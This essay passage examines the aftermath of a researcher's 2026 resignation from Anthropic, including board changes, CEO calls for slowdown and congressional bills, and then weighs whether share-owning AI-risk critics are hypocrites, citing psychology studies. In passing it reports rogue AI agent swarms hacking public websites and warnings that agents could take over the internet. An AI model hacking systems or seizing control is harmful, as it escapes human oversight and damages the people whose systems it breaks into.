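On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Coxon's resignation almost certainly didn't cause this. Choosing a director takes longer than a day, and *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October 2025 OpenAI had promised California's attorney general that within a year it would add a director who sat only on the foundation's board. That deadline was about six weeks away. The report card, written by critics of OpenAI, calls the timing a public relations move during an uproar over the company's safety practices, but that uproar had begun with Hugging Face, not with Coxon's resignation. The appointment changed the balance of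 the board only slightly, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board too.

On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis soon agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours in which the four biggest AI companies set aside years of feuds. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

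*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that he had become convinced "over the last few months". Anthropic's earlier actions support his account, since the company had called in June for a coordinated way to pause and endorsed the employees' letter in July. But he published the essay four days after Coxon's posts and said he mostly agreed with Coxon. Coxon probably affected when Amodei spoke and how strongly. Coxon may also have made it easier for rivals to agree, since a chief executive who disagreed that week would have looked careless.

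Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and within days ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the idea. Those who agreed with him gave up little. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI by September 14, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Most of these can't have been responses to a post from the week before. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) separates new efforts from older ones that the warnings revived. The new efforts included a group of House members interested in small AI businesses. The older ones included Ted Lieu's bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems and a broader bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

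Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their existing bill to have the government assess advanced AI. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites", which suggests that the break-ins prompted them as much as Coxon did.

The most drastic proposal, announced on September 23 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A petition describing the bill on the campaigning site Resistbot, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a creation date of September 10. This suggests that work on the bill began before Coxon resigned, but the petition also calls the bill "introduced", so someone may have edited the text later. Coxon's resignation may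 have helped the bill get attention even if it did not influence the drafting.

He didn't persuade the people who could have passed it quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act until after the November election, and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19. Campaigners had been protesting outside AI companies for years, and the listing would have given them a reason to come without him. His presence probably brought more reporters. But the crowd was just over 100 people, ten weeks after a post with 169 million views, which suggests that few of its readers were ready to do much about it.

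Forlini thinks this was partly Coxon's fault. She complained at the time that his posts were vague, named no project to shut down and suggested no new law, so they were more likely to cause anxiety than change. By November he had a specific proposal, the cap on computing power for training. But he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. A regulator can't do much with a worry about the future, whereas the break-ins had already led California's attorney general to open an investigation four days before Coxon resigned.

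## How a warning is judged when the speaker owns shares

When Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", he was warning of a danger and blaming the companies for it. A reader might ask whether the danger is real, whether Coxon believes in it, and whether someone who still owns OpenAI shares is in any position to blame OpenAI. We can't learn from his shares whether a future model will escape human control. We might learn a little from them about his sincerity, but they matter most to whether he can fairly accuse anyone.

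People often judge whether a warning is true by whether the speaker seems sincere. "If they really believed it, they would sell" is at most an argument that AI researchers are insincere, but many listeners will take it as a reason not to worry about AI. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out someone's inconsistency when they feel threatened by that person, because it helps them reject the message. If so, people who predict human extinction should expect to be called hypocrites often. But a self-serving motive doesn't make either the accusation or a shareholder's warning false.

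### Who can blame an AI company?

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed this problem in *Casting the First Stone*, a 2006 essay about who can condemn terrorism, but his distinctions apply more widely. He noticed that people can answer an accusation without denying it. They can say "Look who's talking", meaning that the critic has done something similar or worse, or "You're involved in it yourself", meaning that the critic shares responsibility for what they condemn. Both replies attack the critic's standing, which is the right to condemn someone given the critic's own conduct. The accusation may still be true, and other people are free to make it.

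If an Anthropic employee condemns OpenAI for racing, critics can reply that Anthropic is racing too. Coxon faces a different objection, because he spent most of three years helping to train OpenAI's models and will profit if the race he objects to makes the company richer.

A speaker's standing matters much less for a warning. If the man who started a fire shouts that the building is burning, everyone should leave, even though he is to blame. Standing also matters less when someone asks for a law. A shareholder who wants Congress to limit AI training at every company, including their own, isn't claiming to be better than anyone else. Most of what Hubinger and Marks wrote in September was a warning of this kind, so it would still hold if they turned out to own millions of dollars of Anthropic stock.

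A critic can also recover some standing by applying the same standard to themselves as to others. According to *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, philosophers have suggested that hypocrites apply strict standards to others and lax ones to themselves. Coxon, for example, can fairly accuse OpenAI of gambling if he accepts that his own research there was part of the gamble.

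Some charges of hypocrisy are also more useful than others. University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes Schaefer and Jeffers's game-theory model of people who send true and false signals about their morals. They think objecting to hypocrisy helps keep moral talk reliable, and that this purpose can help us tell a fair charge from a political one. Suppose an executive calls for restraint in public and lobbies against it in private. Exposing this shows listeners that they shouldn't rely on what the executive says. Pointing out shares that a researcher has already disclosed gives them no such information.

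### Climate researchers who waste energy

Climate scientists have faced similar accusations for years, usually about their flights and their houses. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised the audience to fly less and use less energy at home, and he recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked him about his own energy use. In one version he had a modest home with a low energy bill, while in the other he had a large home with a high bill and had not bought efficient appliances.

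Attari and colleagues combined participants' answers to six questions about the researcher into a credibility score from −1 to +1. The thrifty researcher averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. Support for his policy changed much less. It was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he wasted energy. For the most popular policy, investing in renewable energy, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

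The drop in credibility is less dramatic than it looks. One of the six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and in the wasteful version it plainly wasn't. If people moved from "agree" to "disagree" on that question alone, the score would fall by 0.17, more than a third of the total drop. Other questions asked whether he was sincere and whether his advice was good, so the score combines judgements that we have reason to separate. Judging by the change in support for the policy, which is a better guide, a few people rejected his message because of his house, but most apparently didn't.

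The paper also reports a survey of 1,772 people about researchers who had reduced their carbon footprints. One used to fly all over the world and now flew only twice a year. Another had kept his large house but fitted efficient light bulbs and cut his energy use. People found these partly reformed researchers about as credible as ones with low carbon footprints. This is encouraging for an AI researcher who sells most but not all of their shares, or who forfeits a grant after years of being paid in stock.

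The comparison with shares is loose, however, because the wasteful climate researcher was doing what he told his audience not to do, whereas people who warn about AI rarely tell the public not to own AI shares. The penalty for owning them is therefore probably smaller, unless the speaker has been urging colleagues to give theirs up. The participants were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and they were judging a fictional researcher.

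The researchers took their own results seriously. In *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), Indiana University's account of their earlier study of about 3,000 Americans, Attari said that climate researchers, including herself and her two coauthors, needed to work hard at reducing their carbon footprints.

### Solar panels

In a 2018 study in *Nature*, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues examined people's behaviour as well as their survey answers. They looked at 58 towns in Connecticut where local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited about 63% more households than those who hadn't.

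Some of this difference may have come from the volunteers themselves, since the keenest were probably the most likely to buy panels. But Kraft-Todd and colleagues also ran online experiments, in which people were more willing to follow an organiser who had installed panels because they took this as a sign that the organiser believed in the panels.

This finding implies that owning shares in a company doesn't help someone who is warning about it. Buying a solar panel shows that you think solar panels are a good purchase, and owning Anthropic stock similarly suggests that you think Anthropic will do well, which advertises the company. Forfeiting the stock removes that advertisement and shows that the speaker cares about something more than the money. But it shows belief in extinction less clearly than a panel on the roof shows belief in solar power, because people also give up shares when they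 dislike their manager or want to start a company.

### Hypocrites who admit it

The psychologist Jillian Jordan and three colleagues argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites deceive them. When someone condemns cheating, we assume they don't cheat and think better of them. If we then find out that they cheat, we feel duped.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports five online experiments testing the claim in its title. In the first, 619 people read stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating in a chemistry exam or an athlete taking drugs. They thought more highly of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved. In the second, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In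 the third, where characters downloaded music illegally, people rated one who had condemned the practice lower than one who had denied doing it. The difference was modest, and a smaller replication didn't confirm it.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to shareholders. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it too. People judged them no more harshly than others who did the same thing but never criticised anybody. In the fifth experiment, a hypocrite admitted to something equally bad but unrelated, and people did not forgive the hypocrisy.

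Suppose a researcher who owns $2 million of stock in her company gives a speech attacking the race for profit in AI. If she doesn't mention her shares, listeners will probably assume that she has few or none, and the speech will be well received until a journalist finds out about them. If she discloses them at the start, listeners won't form that false impression. The experiments suggest that disclosing the shares will do her little harm, but that leaving them out will do her much more if someone finds out. They also suggest that saying she feels guilty about working at the company won't help her if she doesn't mention the shares.

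Candour may save a speaker's reputation without making her advice any more accurate, as the experiments with coin jars showed. People can also think less of a speaker for being honest about a complicated position. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 people in total. Those who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, were less popular than those who said it is never acceptable and lied anyway.

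Carlsmith wants nobody to build superintelligence yet, but he accepts shares from a company that is trying to. An audience may prefer someone who says flatly that nobody should build it and keeps quiet about their own financial stake. Acting on that preference would be bad because insiders would learn to hide what they think and what they own.

*Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, by O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, discusses another theory, which is harder on shareholders. On this view, people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys a moral benefit they don't deserve, even if they deceive nobody. An employee who quietly gives 5% of her shares to charity, and then feels much better about keeping the other 95%, might strike people as a hypocrite although she never boasted about it. Disclosing her shares would not fix this, since she misled nobody. She would have to give more or feel less good about what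 she kept.

### How people judged Coxon

The press treated the shares Coxon gave up as a reason to take him more seriously. Mills put them in her headline and wrote that the disclosure "raises the stakes" of his resignation, but she gave his OpenAI shares one sentence. Goertzel and Thayer, who were much more suspicious of him, focused on his links with effective altruism, although the shares he had kept would have been an easier target.

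It isn't clear how much he gave up. The median Anthropic engineer reportedly earns $245,000 to $317,000 a year in stock, so four months' stock would be worth roughly $80,000 to $105,000, and a pretraining researcher may well earn more. This is a real sacrifice, though far smaller than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. It is more impressive because he could have waited two months, left with six months' stock, and posted the same warning. Either he thought the matter was too urgent to wait, or he didn't care much about the money, and both are good signs of sincerity.

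Readers could easily misjudge a former Anthropic employee's sacrifice. When Fortune published the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), its headline referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent four months at Anthropic. Someone who had worked there for three years would probably have left with a lot of stock.

Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, called Coxon "a relatively junior researcher" and reported that his post gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior and still worked at Anthropic, commented that he was correct. Coxon had given up his shares, but that was not what persuaded people that his account was accurate. Hubinger was a useful witness, whether or not he owned Anthropic shares, because he was confirming something that could embarrass his employer.

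Hubinger's confirmation was more qualified than many people realised. Gold and colleagues report that he soon added a clarification, pointing to a risk report in which Anthropic gives current AI little chance of gaining the kind of power he feared. They also put his estimate of the chance of extinction in the next decade at under 10%, whereas Axios and paddo put it at over 10%. Anyone judging whether the warning is true would learn more from resolving that disagreement than from finding out what Hubinger owns.

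The shares Coxon kept are more relevant to his remarks at Stanford in November, when he accused Huang and Sacks of only saying things that benefit their stock price. Anyone who knows about his OpenAI stock could obviously accuse him of the same thing, but the accusation would be weak because the limits he wanted would probably hurt that stock. He was also frank at Stanford about how little he thought he had achieved, which makes him more likeable. But if Jordan and colleagues are right, that frankness is no substitute for disclosing his shares. It helps that he told Mills about them the day after he resigned, although the amount would have been useful too.

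Speaking at a protest outside Anthropic ten days later may have helped his credibility, because it fits his message, or hurt it, by making him look less like a witness and more like a campaigner. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) notes that environmental scientists have argued for years about how activism affects their credibility, with very little evidence.

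### Saving for a future that may not come

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has stopped saving for retirement because of his fears about AI. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes him as saying that he has a retirement account from his time as a Google engineer but hasn't paid into it for a decade. He doesn't think disaster is certain: "I think we could absolutely still stop this race."

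People who think AI could kill everyone can reasonably make different decisions about saving. Suppose someone can spend $10,000 now or invest it for 30 years at 5% a year above inflation, which would turn it into about $43,000. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it, the investment is still worth about $39,000 on average. In money alone, the chance of extinction would have to be above 77% before the investment was worth less than the original $10,000. So Soares's decision not to save makes sense for someone very pessimistic, but a researcher who puts the chance at 10% should save almost as much as anyone else, because they have a 90% chance of needing the money in old age.

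The same reasoning applies to shares, which may be more attractive to someone who takes AI seriously. If AI learns to do most jobs without killing anyone, salaries could fall sharply while AI companies become enormously valuable. But shares in other AI companies would also protect the researcher against that fall in salaries.

Soares's lack of pension contributions is good evidence that he believes what he says, because he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong, but it isn't evidence that he is right. In 2011 the economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues ran an experiment with followers of a radio preacher who had predicted that the world would end on May 21. Most of them preferred $5 immediately to as much as $500 four weeks later, after the predicted date. They clearly believed the prediction, but it was wrong.

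### Judging a particular person

Share ownership is a poor basis for judging someone unless we know how large the stake is compared with everything else they have. A researcher with $50,000 of stock and a paid-off house has little reason to shade the truth to protect it. Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity was 85% of his family's wealth, which would give most people a strong reason to keep quiet.

It matters whether the speaker could have sold their shares. Ho told Roytburg that he was "just stuck" with his, and Coxon is probably stuck too. Many Anthropic employees can give the same reason for keeping their shares in early December 2026, but only until the lock-up ends. If an employee says in December that they would sell if they could, it will be easy to check by the summer whether they did.

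A speaker who discloses their shares before giving a warning is fairer to listeners than one who confirms owning them after a journalist calls. The disclosure should also say, at least roughly, how much the speaker holds and whether they plan to sell or donate any of it.

Coxon no longer decides anything at OpenAI, so his shares there can affect only what he says, and other people can check much of that. A manager who approves the release of new models can do far more damage with a biased judgement, even without speaking publicly. The most important conflicts of interest probably belong to people the public doesn't know, though critics tend to look hardest at those who give interviews.

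It's only fair to ask people who warn about AI what they have given up before calling them hypocrites for owning shares. The sacrifices Coxon and Kokotajlo made are well known, but others are harder to see. A researcher may have argued for a delay that annoyed the whole company, or turned down a much better offer to work on something more dangerous.
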